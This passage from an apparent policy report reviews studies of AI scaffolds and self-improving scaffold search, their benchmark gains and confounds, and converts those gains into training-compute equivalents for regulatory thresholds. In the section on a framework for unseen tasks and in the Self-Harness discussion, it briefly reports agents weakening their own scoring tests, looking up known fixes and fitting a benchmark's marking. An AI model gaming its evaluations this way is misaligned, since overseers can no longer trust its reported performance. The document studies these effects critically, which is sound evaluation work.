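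They then asked the model to write a program that chose the moves itself. On the one-player games, these programs averaged 0.870, against 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting. GPT-5.2 still won more individual games, five to three, with eight ties. Testing the GPT-5.2 models cost about $640, while the programs cost almost nothing to run because they contain no language model. A law that attaches duties to the model inside a system would therefore have nothing to apply to in these programs. So far, though, this approach works only for narrow tasks with clear rules.

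Self-Harness, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, extended the idea in June 2026 to general computer work. Zhang and colleagues tested three models, MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GLM-5, and each model proposed the changes to its own scaffold. They divided the tasks into a held-in set, whose failures the proposer could learn about, and a held-out set, which it never saw. In each round the model made several distinct proposals, each aimed at one recurring failure. If Δ_in and Δ_out are the changes in the number of passes on the two sets, the system accepted a proposal only when

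Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_out ≥ 0 and at least one of them is above 0

An edit that gained ten held-in tasks but lost one held-out task would fail this test. When several compatible edits passed in the same round, the system merged them.

All three models improved on all three benchmarks. On a subset of 64 of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, MiniMax M2.5's score rose from 42.2 to 53.9 per cent, Qwen3.5's from 18.0 to 36.7 and GLM-5's from 46.1 to 57.0. The gains on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks ranged from 3.5 points for GLM-5 to 22 for Qwen3.5. On 180 AppWorld tasks, GLM-5 went from 44.4 to 85.0 per cent, the largest of the nine gains.

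The held-out scores also rose, but they are weaker evidence than held-out scores usually are. The system used them to choose which edits to keep, rejecting any that lowered them, so they were unlikely to fall. They also come from few tasks. The Terminal-Bench percentages imply 21 held-out tasks with two attempts each, so MiniMax M2.5's rise from 40.5 to 61.9 per cent amounts to nine more passes in 42 attempts.

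The starting scaffold was also deliberately minimal, with a short prompt and basic tools for files and commands. This is a fair test of whether a model can improve its own scaffold, but it leaves easy gains that a commercial developer would probably have made already. In one AppWorld task, GLM-5 with the starting scaffold read only the first page of a list of transactions and gave a written answer when the task called only for an action. With the new scaffold, it read every page, changed all 12 records and left the answer blank. Reading every page is good practice in any app, but leaving the answer blank looks more like learning how AppWorld marks its tasks. Zhang and colleagues warn that some accepted edits may reflect the benchmark.

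The practical requirements were modest. Zhang and colleagues used MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5 through commercial online services and ran Qwen3.5 on four Nvidia H200 chips. The method doesn't require access to a model's weights, so a downstream developer that rents a model can run the same loop without help from the company that built it.

### Improving the improver

These loops do not change their own rules, such as how many proposals to request and when to accept one. Seong and colleagues, at a company called Sylph.AI, propose a second loop that would change those rules too, but their paper reports no experiments. In the inner loop, a worker agent attempts a task, an evaluator agent diagnoses and scores the attempt, and an evolution agent rewrites the worker's scaffold. The outer loop runs this process on many tasks, then edits the evaluator, the evolution agent and the starting scaffold. It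 rates each version of the process by averaging the best score from each inner loop. They want a procedure that adapts quickly to new kinds of tasks, and the company plans to sell a product based on it.

Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, tested a design of this kind on BALROG, a collection of text-based games. A single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, played the games, rewrote its scaffold and rewrote the strategy for rewriting the scaffold. Zhou switched off the model's extended reasoning during play, so that longer thinking could not account for the gains, but left it on for the rewriting. Each search ran for five rounds.

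The average score over five game environments rose from 18.9 with the original scaffold to 33.1 with a fixed strategy and 41.4 with a strategy that could change. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42.1 on the public leaderboard, though without a scaffold tuned to these games. The final scores came from new random versions of the same tasks the search had used.

Zhou also ran a stricter test on three groups of puzzles, keeping a fifth of each group out of the search. The new scaffolds raised average progress from 3 to 98 per cent on one group and from 18 to 100 per cent on another, but reached only 36 per cent on the third. The changing strategy made almost no difference, since the fixed one scored 100, 96 and 34 per cent on the same groups. The fixed strategy left little room for improvement on two of the groups, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit, but the evidence for a second loop comes from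 the weaker of the two tests.

In NetHack, the hardest of the games, the score rose only from 0 to 0.2. Zhou gives two reasons. The model could not play well enough to make progress, and because nearly every attempt scored zero, the search could not distinguish a slightly better scaffold from a slightly worse one.

### A cleaner test on unseen tasks

Shah and Kathrotia's framework, published in November 2026, sorts more than a dozen systems by who proposes the changes, what code they may edit and where the scoring program is kept. The scoring program's location matters because a search will exploit any route to a higher score. They cite audits in which self-improving agents weakened the tests used to score them, and others in which agents looked up the correct fix in a project's history. They advise keeping the tests and logs where the agent can't write to them, and removing the history before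 testing.

Their own experiment followed these rules on SWE-bench Lite, another set of real software faults. They used 20 tasks for the search and validation and kept 40 for the final test, half of which came from a different software project. Gemini 3.8 Flash did the tasks, and a stronger Gemini model rewrote the scaffold. The seed scaffold, 142 lines of code with a limit of 12 turns, solved 2 of the 40 test tasks. After 100 trial runs, a search that changed one part of the scaffold at a time and tested each change produced one that solved 16.

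Giving the seed scaffold three attempts per task did not help, and it still solved 2 of the 40. Adding written advice to the prompt lowered the number to 1, even though the first rule told the model not to finish with an empty or untested correction. The rule worked once code enforced it by blocking the model from finishing with such a correction. An unrestricted rewrite of the whole scaffold solved 17 tasks but used about 450,000 tokens per task, nearly ten times as many as the tested version.

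Shah and Kathrotia then moved the tested scaffold, unchanged, to the stronger Gemini 4 Argon, which solved 15 of the 40 tasks, up from 4 with the seed scaffold. The improvement carried over, but the low starting figures suggest that the seed was holding both models back. Gemini 4 Argon also did no better than the weaker model in the finished scaffold. Much of the gain probably came from fixing weaknesses in the seed, so a team that already used a good public scaffold should expect less.

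### The results side by side

The starting figures in the table are for the best starting scaffold, except in mathematics, where they are for runs without lookup of solved problems. Scores are percentages, except for the game rewards in *AutoHarness*.

| Source | Who rewrote the scaffold | Model doing the tasks | Benchmark | Before → after | Tasks in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | GPT-OSS-120B | Text classification | 40.9 → 48.6 | Unseen examples |
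| | Same | Five models | Olympiad mathematics | 34.1 → 38.8 | Unseen |
| | Same | Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 74.7 → 76.4 | Same as in search |
| | Same | Haiku 4.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 33.7 → 37.6 | Same as in search |
| Lou and colleagues | The model itself | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 one-player games | 0.673 → 0.745 | New plays of same games |
| Zhang and colleagues (*Self-Harness*) | The model itself | MiniMax M2.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 / SWE-bench Verified / AppWorld | 42.2 → 53.9 / 46.0 → 52.5 / 48.6 → 58.9 | All used in search or acceptance |
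| | The model itself | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Same three | 18.0 → 36.7 / 19.5 → 41.5 / 22.5 → 52.2 | Same |
| | The model itself | GLM-5 | Same three | 46.1 → 57.0 / 52.0 → 55.5 / 44.4 → 85.0 | Same |
| Zhou | The model itself | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | BALROG, five environments | 18.9 → 41.4 | New versions of same tasks |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 mini | Average of three benchmarks | 33.0 → 44.6 | Unseen |
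| Shah and Kathrotia | A stronger Gemini model | Gemini 3.8 Flash | SWE-bench Lite | 5.0 → 40.0 | Unseen |

The unseen tests show that automatic search can find real improvements. They don't establish a typical gain, because the two smallest gains in the table started from strong public scaffolds and several of the largest started from deliberately simple ones.

### What improves itself

The model's weights stay the same in all of these experiments, so "self-improving" describes the system as a whole, and often only loosely. In Meta-Harness, Claude Code improves another system's scaffold while its own stays the same. Self-Harness comes closer to self-improvement because the model proposes edits from inside the current scaffold, so an edit that helps it with the tasks might also help it write the next proposal. But the method of grouping failures and the rule for accepting edits, both written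 by the researchers, don't change.

STOP and Zhou's system can each change only part of the improvement procedure. STOP cannot change its scoring function or the language model. Zhou's system can rewrite its search strategy but not the code that carries out the rewriting.

Zhou found that the largest gain usually came in the first round. If improvements made the improver much better, later rounds should have brought larger gains. In one game, performance peaked in the fourth round and fell in the fifth. Five rounds are too few to rule out a scaffold that keeps accelerating by itself, but they showed no sign of one. Lee and colleagues expect their loop to improve mainly as new coding agents appear, and those agents depend on newly trained models as well as better scaffolds.

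Some researchers have begun to change the model's weights as well as its scaffold. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model while the model also edits its scaffold. It reports results comparable to Meta-Harness on text classification, without using a stronger model to propose the changes. A compute rule can count this training, but for a model this size the amount is likely far below any current threshold.

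## How much downstream developers gain, and how much comes from the model

Most of the gains in the previous section come from researchers testing their own methods. When outsiders ran the same model in different scaffolds, its scores differed by between zero and almost 30 points. The largest differences are between the best and worst scaffolds. The gain over a competent simple scaffold is often under 10 points, but it can be far larger on unfamiliar tasks that the model can only partly do.

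### One model in several scaffolds

The most data comes from software repair. Epoch AI found that the choice of scaffold affected results on SWE-bench Verified more than any other choice in running the benchmark. Switching scaffolds changed scores by up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and up to 15 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much scores on the same benchmark varied by scaffold and by model, using 134 public submissions from 2023 to 2025. For models that appeared in at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points. For scaffolds that ran several models, the median gap between the best and worst model was 12.0 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the widest range, from 33.6 to 63.4 per cent across nine scaffolds.

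These figures do not isolate the scaffold's effect. A team with a better scaffold may also have put more work into everything else. More than half of the submissions had to be left out because they didn't name their model clearly enough. When a team later resubmitted under the same scaffold and model names, the score typically moved by about 5 points, and in one case by 23, presumably because the software had changed.

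*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is a controlled comparison of five models in three scaffolds, with predictions registered in advance. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. The second split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. In the third, the model wrote a full plan before carrying it out.

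On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold ranged from 4 points for GPT-5.5 to 23 for Claude Haiku 4.5. On the harder ones, it ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.5 to 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Excluding runs that crashed because of a software fault doubled Claude Opus 4.7's gap on the harder questions, from 14 points to 28. The scaffolds differed in planning, but ReAct also had a different web tool from the other two.

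METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, found no clear difference between the scaffolds it compared. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes human experts. Claude Opus 4.5 did equally well in ReAct and in Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5 did somewhat worse in OpenAI's Codex than in Triframe, but the difference could easily be chance. Triframe is a METR scaffold that generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the highest-rated one.

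Both commercial scaffolds are designed for a person to check in, but METR's tests had no user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering the absent user further help. Still, if a simple loop can match a commercial product, much of the variation in other comparisons probably comes from scaffolds that keep a model from performing as well as it can.

The most useful comparison for the law is between the scaffold a model's developer sells and one built by someone else, because the developer can easily test the model in its own scaffold. Vaughan (2026) reproduces the June 2026 leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the command-line benchmark. Tunguz (2026), an investor, reports coding results from the security company Endor Labs, including results for Cursor, a commercial coding tool that runs other companies' models.

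| Model | Test | Developer's own scaffold | Someone else's scaffold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Codex, 83.4% | Terminus 2, 78.2% | Vaughan |
| GPT-5.5 | Endor Labs | Codex, 61.5% | Cursor, 87.2% | Tunguz |
| Opus 4.7 | Endor Labs | Claude Code, 87.2% | Cursor, 91.1% | Tunguz |
| Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Code, 58.0% | Best public starting scaffold, 74.7% | Lee and colleagues |
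| Opus 4.5 | Time horizon | Claude Code | ReAct, no significant difference | METR |
| GPT-5 | Time horizon | Codex | Triframe, no significant difference | METR |

The outside scaffold's results range from 5 points worse to 26 points better. GPT-5.5 ranks first on Terminal-Bench when run in Codex, so the 26-point gap may reflect a poor fit between Codex and Endor Labs' tasks more than any special strength of Cursor. A new model can change the score by a similar amount. In Claude Code, Opus 4.7 scored 69.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and its successor, Opus 4.8, scored 78.9.

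Scaffolds often change the cost of a result more than its accuracy. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, pass rates differed by at most 8 points, while tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and found cases where changing the scaffold made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. In their data, scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than models did. But most of their comparisons were between a general scaffold and one built for the benchmark, and the benchmark-specific scaffold may not do as well on other tasks.

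Automatic search can also find such savings. *SoL-Pi* (Han, 2026) reports a scaffold that roughly matched its starting scaffold's scores while using 45 to 49 per cent fewer tokens with GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. These savings still matter for capability, because a developer can use the saved tokens for more attempts.

A scaffold affects results partly by steering the model towards more reliable methods. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of published research. In Claude Code, Opus 4.6 took 41 per cent of its answers from the text output of the original code and 3 per cent from looking at charts. In another scaffold, CORE-Agent, the same model took 21 per cent from text output and 31 per cent from charts. CORE-Agent also led models to rewrite broken code more often instead of fixing it directly. On tasks where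 agents had tried both approaches, rewrites succeeded 68 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for direct fixes.

Changing the scaffold can also change which model looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how well model rankings agree across scaffolds, where 1 is full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, although the second estimate is very uncertain.

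### Four confounds

A higher score after a scaffold search doesn't always mean a better scaffold. It can come from extra attempts, tuning on the test tasks, or a weak starting point. Even a real gain may disappear when a new model comes out.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, set out to separate some of these effects. Earlier papers, they point out, had not compared scaffold search with simpler ways of spending the same number of attempts. They gave every method five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1:

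- five independent attempts in the original scaffold
- one attempt followed by four rounds of revision
- a search for a better scaffold for all the tasks, using a published method called Agentic Harness Engineering
- a search that rewrote the scaffold separately for each task

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini each tried all four, starting from a scaffold whose only tool ran commands.

Extra inference explained most of the apparent gain. When the methods could see the test results, at least one of the general search's five attempts succeeded on 79.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 67.6 per cent for a single attempt with the original scaffold. But five attempts with the original scaffold reached 82.0 per cent, and repeated revision reached 87.1 per cent. On a single attempt, the scaffold from the search solved 69.7 per cent, about 2 points more than the original.

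When the search relied on the model's judgment of its own work instead of test results, it averaged 67.4 per cent, worse than the 68.2 per cent from a single attempt without search. Having the model pick the best of five attempts averaged 72.3 per cent. GPT-5.4's score fell by almost 6 points with the search.

The 2-point gain also came from tasks the search had already used. To check for tuning on the test tasks, Wang and colleagues ran the search on 45 tasks, chose a winner on 10 more and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2 per cent both before and after the search. A more blatant case is τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that other researchers found worked examples overlapping with the test tasks in one of the benchmark's official scaffolds, which shows them to the model.

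Wang and colleagues' flat result does not rule out gains from automatic search. Thirty-four tasks are too few to detect a gain of 2 or 3 points, though probably enough to detect one of 10. The experiment also tested only one general search method, for five rounds, with the component that looks up ready-made scaffolds switched off. Some of the gains on unseen tasks in the previous section came from much larger searches.

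Measuring from a weak starting scaffold can double the reported gain. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into unfamiliar games without instructions and scores how efficiently it finishes them compared with humans. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 4.6 in Codex, 21.1 in a visual scaffold designed for such games, and 38.2 when it could rewrite the visual scaffold while playing. The gain is 34 points measured from Codex and 17 measured from the visual scaffold. The same caution applies to Zhang and colleagues' *Causal Improvement Graph*, in which GPT-5 mini rose from 17.6 to 29.4 per cent on unseen Terminal-Bench tasks. That gain is real, but it was measured from a scaffold that failed on more than four in five tasks.

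The 17-point gain on ARC-AGI-3 holds up better than most gains under the other checks. Wang and colleagues measured it against the same visual scaffold with the same limit of 2,000 actions, so extra inference is an unlikely explanation. Claude Opus 4.8 gained even more, rising from 43.3 to 77.5. Its score reached 59.3 when it could rewrite only its memory, and adding new tools and written skills accounted for the remaining gain. One tool the agents wrote compared successive game frames to show what had changed.

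On a set of long strategy and dungeon games, with Claude Code and Codex as the starting scaffolds, the gains were 6 points for Opus 4.8 and 4 for GPT-5.4. Wang and colleagues think games suit this method because they leave room for improvement, reward adaptation and give detailed feedback. But each rewritten scaffold was written for a single game, so a start-up could reuse the procedure but not necessarily the scaffold.

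One scaffold's advantage over another can also shrink because a new model can do without the extra help. In Liu and colleagues' data, a scaffold from the company EPAM solved 95 more of the 500 tasks than SWE-agent, a widely used research scaffold, when both ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 51 more when both ran Claude Sonnet 4.

### What downstream developers have built

Developers who announce a striking result seldom separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) observes that researchers rarely do so either. The best-known result from the start-up Poetiq is an exception because it has a fairly clear baseline.

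In November 2025, Poetiq built a system on Google's Gemini 3 Pro for ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. According to The Decoder, the system has the model write a program to solve the puzzle, then runs the program, corrects its errors and combines several independent runs. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, verified the system's score of 54 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 31 per cent, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025).

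The 23 points combine systems gain with inference gain. Poetiq's system cost about $30 per puzzle, while the best plain commercial model, Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 per cent for $2.20. But spending more on inference doesn't explain the whole gain. Google's own mode for longer reasoning, Gemini 3 Deep Think, scored 45 per cent at $77 per puzzle, so Poetiq scored 9 points higher for less than half the cost.

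New models soon overtook Poetiq's result. By March 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 83.3 per cent without Poetiq's scaffold, according to IntuitionLabs, so the scaffold was at most a few months ahead of plain models. Newer scaffolded systems scored 95 to 98 per cent, so the lead over plain models had narrowed to between 10 and 15 points, partly because plain models were already closer to the maximum score. Poetiq says that its puzzle solver is specialised but that the system that produced it is general.

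Credit is harder to divide between developer and model in a case from mathematics. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reports that the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. The result means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof checker Lean has certified the proof, and human experts have read and understood it, according to Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026).

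That success alone doesn't show how much the scaffold contributed. Three days allows a lot of inference, and Wang and colleagues' results show how easily gains from extra attempts can be mistaken for gains from a better scaffold. Measuring the scaffold's contribution would require running the same model on the same problem, with the same budget, in a simple loop. Even then, a result on one problem would be weak evidence about the average gain.

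Third parties have also built systems that find software flaws, and Goemans and colleagues cite several as evidence that teams with few resources can advance capability. They also cite a state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Claude Code in autumn 2025. These examples show that third parties can build such systems, but they don't show how much better the systems perform than the models inside them.

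The closest thing to an estimate comes from firms testing frontier models for cyber defence, which told the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, that the value they get depends less on the model than on the harness. This is their impression, not a measurement, and the FCA's "harness" includes governance and human oversight as well as software. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI*, an article on designing such harnesses, treats them as a practical engineering problem for the firms that use the models.

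### Whether the model is the limit

Scaffolds matter less for regulation if the base model sets a limit on capability that no scaffold can exceed. Terminal-Bench offers some evidence of such a limit. Wang and colleagues suggest that a basic prompt and a tool for running commands are enough for most tasks a model can solve at all, and that the remaining failures come from the model's reasoning. NetHack looks similar, because Zhou's search barely raised the score above zero.

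The overlap between leading systems also suggests that much of their performance comes from the underlying models. The top ten submissions to SWE-bench Verified all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks, and none solved 51 others. When Liu and colleagues compared pairs of leading systems, the stronger one had typically solved about 94 per cent of the tasks that the weaker one had. If scaffolds gave models distinct new abilities, different teams' systems should differ more in which tasks they solve. But the teams may have settled on similar scaffold designs, which would make the overlap weaker evidence that the models are responsible.

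A scaffold that kept getting better at improving itself might eventually exceed such a ceiling. Wen (2026) concludes in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing them. The studies do not yet show self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

Goemans and colleagues, by contrast, argue that basic tools and prompts add less as models improve, while complex systems can add more because a strong model can use many tools over many steps. Wang and colleagues' results on games fit this prediction. On ARC-AGI-3, rewriting the scaffold added 34 points for Opus 4.8, the stronger player, and 17 for GPT-5.6 Terra. However, the two models come from different companies and may differ in other ways, and both improved by about 80 per cent relative to their starting scores.

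Other results go against the prediction. Epoch AI found that scaffolds have a larger effect on weaker models. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Meta-Harness raised the score of the smaller model, Haiku 4.5, more than that of Opus 4.6. Starace predicted smaller gaps for stronger models but did not find that pattern. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 had the largest gap when the analysis excluded crashed runs, but Haiku 4.5 had the largest when the analysis counted them as failures.

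Differences in how much room a model has to improve explain much of this disagreement. A strong model already solves most of the tasks on an older benchmark, so a scaffold can add little. On tasks that are still hard for it, the same model can gain a great deal. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, Opus 4.8's score rose from 14 to a perfect 100 when it could rewrite its scaffold, while GPT-5.6 Terra's stayed at about zero. In another, Opus 4.8's score rose from 0.6 to 100, so a score near zero in one scaffold is weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

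The data favour the view that the model limits what scaffolds can achieve, but that available scaffolds often fall well short of that limit on new and difficult tasks. They also give some support to the idea that strong models gain the most from scaffolds on such tasks. If so, the systems that the rules miss because of scaffolds will mostly be built on models above the compute threshold. Gundlach and colleagues also think that scaffolds probably help expensive models more, but say that their data can't show it.

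Goemans and colleagues add that once people know how to build a scaffold, the method spreads freely, whereas a company can keep a model's weights private. Scaffolds are easy to copy. All the winning solutions in the ARC Prize 2025 contest are open source, and the scaffolding behind Claude Code leaked by accident, as Gundlach and colleagues note.

A copied scaffold may not work as well with another model. Meta-Harness found a mathematics scaffold that also helped models not used in the search, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the same change of scaffold raised some models' scores on GAIA and lowered others'. In Liu and colleagues' data, the ranking of EPAM's scaffold and Agentless reversed when the model changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o. Gundlach and colleagues also suspect that companies such as Anthropic can gain an advantage by training a model inside their own scaffold, which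 a downstream developer that only rents the model cannot do.

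## Converting scaffold and inference gains into training compute

A scaffold's benefit is measured in benchmark points, but compute thresholds are set in FLOP. Judging whether a scaffolded model below the threshold performs like a model above it therefore requires converting the benchmark gain into an equivalent amount of training compute. Researchers have done this either by estimating how much extra training would have raised the score by the same amount, or by measuring how much inference compute can replace a given amount of training.

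### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, applied the first method to improvements made after a model's initial training. The compute-equivalent gain, k, is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement:

k = C′ / C

Here C is the compute that went into the enhanced model, and C′ is the compute needed to train an unenhanced model to the same score, assuming efficient training in both cases. If a scaffold has a k of 5, the 9×10^24 FLOP model from the earlier examples performs like an unenhanced model trained with 4.5×10^25 FLOP. With a k of 20, it performs like one trained with 1.8×10^26 FLOP, which is above both the American and European thresholds.

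This model is close enough to the European threshold that a k of 1.2 would put it above. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the outcome depends more on the size of k. A k of 5 gives 5×10^24 FLOP, which is still below the threshold, while a k of 20 gives 2×10^25 FLOP, which is above it.

Davidson and colleagues searched published papers for cases in which a smaller model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it, and ran no experiments of their own. In one paper, a small version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each school maths problem, and a second model, called a verifier, picked the one most likely to be correct. This system beat the full-size GPT-3, which had used about 26 times as much training compute. The k for verification on that benchmark is therefore at least about 26.

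They sometimes estimated k from the trend when no such pair existed. In another maths experiment, 200 times as much training compute raised the score by 20 points, while a better way of training the verifier raised it by 8. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, 8 points equal the gain from 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much training compute.

Most of the enhancements studied had a k above 5, and some above 20. The table gives one example of each type. The results date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly concern models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, which are far weaker than current ones.

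| Type | Example | k | One-off training cost, as a share of the original | Inference cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, which uses a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought, which asks the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches over possible actions | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
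| Choosing solutions | A verifier picks from 100 attempts | Over 26 on school maths | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in maths | 10% | Unchanged |

This additional compute would make little difference under the laws. Even the fine-tuning on scientific text, which used the most compute of these examples, took a tenth of the original training compute, well below the third at which a modifier becomes a provider under the European guidelines. If the developer of the 9×10^24 model did proportionally as much fine-tuning itself, its total would reach 9.9×10^24, still under the threshold.

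The scaffolding figure is one of the least certain. It comes from GPT-3.5 in the LATS scaffold beating GPT-4 with a basic prompt. OpenAI has not published either model's training compute, and the tenfold difference between them is an outside estimate. Davidson and colleagues found too little data to calculate a k for two other scaffolds.

They also sharply lowered one of their figures. The k of 9 for chain of thought came from PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little text for its size. Extra compute therefore improved performance less than it should have, which made chain of thought look better by comparison. With newer models from Anthropic and a less mathematical set of tasks, k fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks.

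On the eighth, a set of algebra problems, step-by-step reasoning raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points, but the formula gave 0.05, which would indicate serious harm. The formula failed because, without step-by-step reasoning, the larger model scored worse than the smaller one, so there was no upward trend to measure the gain against.

### Newer estimates and a moving baseline

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) applies the same idea to more recent systems. It fits an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then uses it to estimate how much training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, where o1 scored 29 points higher, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the estimates range from 1 to 100 times, with a central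 figure of about 10.

Epoch AI tried to separate the effects of extra training and longer thinking using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking. It found that the two contributed about equally. The estimate assumes Claude 3.7 Sonnet is just Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. If the total k is 10 and the two parts multiply, each is worth about 3. Neither part measures a scaffold, so the estimate is more informative about models that a threshold misses than about systems built on them.

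*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements after initial training, including tools, prompting and scaffolds, add a further factor of 3 each year. At that rate, the 9×10^24 model would perform like a 2.7×10^25 model after one year and pass the equivalent of 10^26 early in the third. This assumes that new techniques help an old model as much as a new one, which is doubtful because many techniques help larger and more capable models more.

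The size of k depends on the starting point, as gains in benchmark points do. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) tested this in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, using agents that build machine-learning models for competitions. They first compared a model that could only write out a complete program with the same model in a basic coding environment, where it could look at the data, run code and fix errors. The basic environment improved results more than anything else they tried.

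With the same frontier model, hardware and time, none of four elaborate published scaffolds did better than a single long session in that environment with a few simple tools. Some additions may have hurt performance. Three copies of the agent that ran in parallel and could message each other won a medal on 33 per cent of tasks, against 56 per cent for a single agent, although this comparison used only 14 tasks.

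Brilliantov and colleagues don't calculate k, but their results imply that it could be large when measured from a model that only writes text and close to 1 when measured from a simple agent. An elaborate scaffold outperformed the simple agent on average only with the smallest model they tested, Gemma 4 31B, and that difference was within the margin of error.

Better training methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that this compute falls by a factor of about 60 each year. The estimate relies on partly subjective weights. If it is right, a k of 20 equals about nine months of progress in training, and a k of 5 equals less than five months. An old model in a good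 scaffold could still be stronger than the threshold suggests, but newer models trained with the same compute would soon overtake it even without a scaffold.

### Trading training for inference

The second conversion starts from a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute on the vertical axis. A curve of equal capability joins the combinations that reach the same score, such as 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond. Along the middle of the curve, a model with less training compute can reach that score by using more inference compute.

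According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, training and inference compute can be traded for each other only over a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The curve is roughly L-shaped. It rises almost vertically below a certain amount of training, because no amount of inference is enough there, and it flattens at the other end, because even a very well-trained model needs some minimum of inference to answer.

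Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that ten times as much inference improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training, and that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. For the model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP, ten times as much inference would be about equivalent to training it with between 2.7×10^25 and 9×10^25 FLOP.

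The conversion rate comes from a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson, as does the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. Ord's Forethought essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites that study and a 2021 paper. The agreement between these works is therefore not independent confirmation, and the evidence behind them predates reasoning models.

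*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), written during a fellowship with MIRI's governance team, provides more recent data. It groups models by estimated training compute and averages each group's ten best scores at each level of token use. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens for the benchmark run, while those trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million.

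Ruiloba Portilla concludes that saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. The token counts don't support that figure. Their ratio is 1,600,000 / 111,300, or about 14, which is 1.2 orders of magnitude. An increase of 1.4 orders of magnitude would be a factor of 25, or about 2.8 million tokens.

The correction makes inference a somewhat better substitute for training. At the corrected value of 1.2, using ten times the tokens has about the same effect as using 7 times the training compute, compared with about 5 times at 1.4. The 9×10^24 FLOP model would perform like one trained with about 6.5×10^25 FLOP instead of 4.7×10^25. Both figures fall between the European and American thresholds and within Ord's range.

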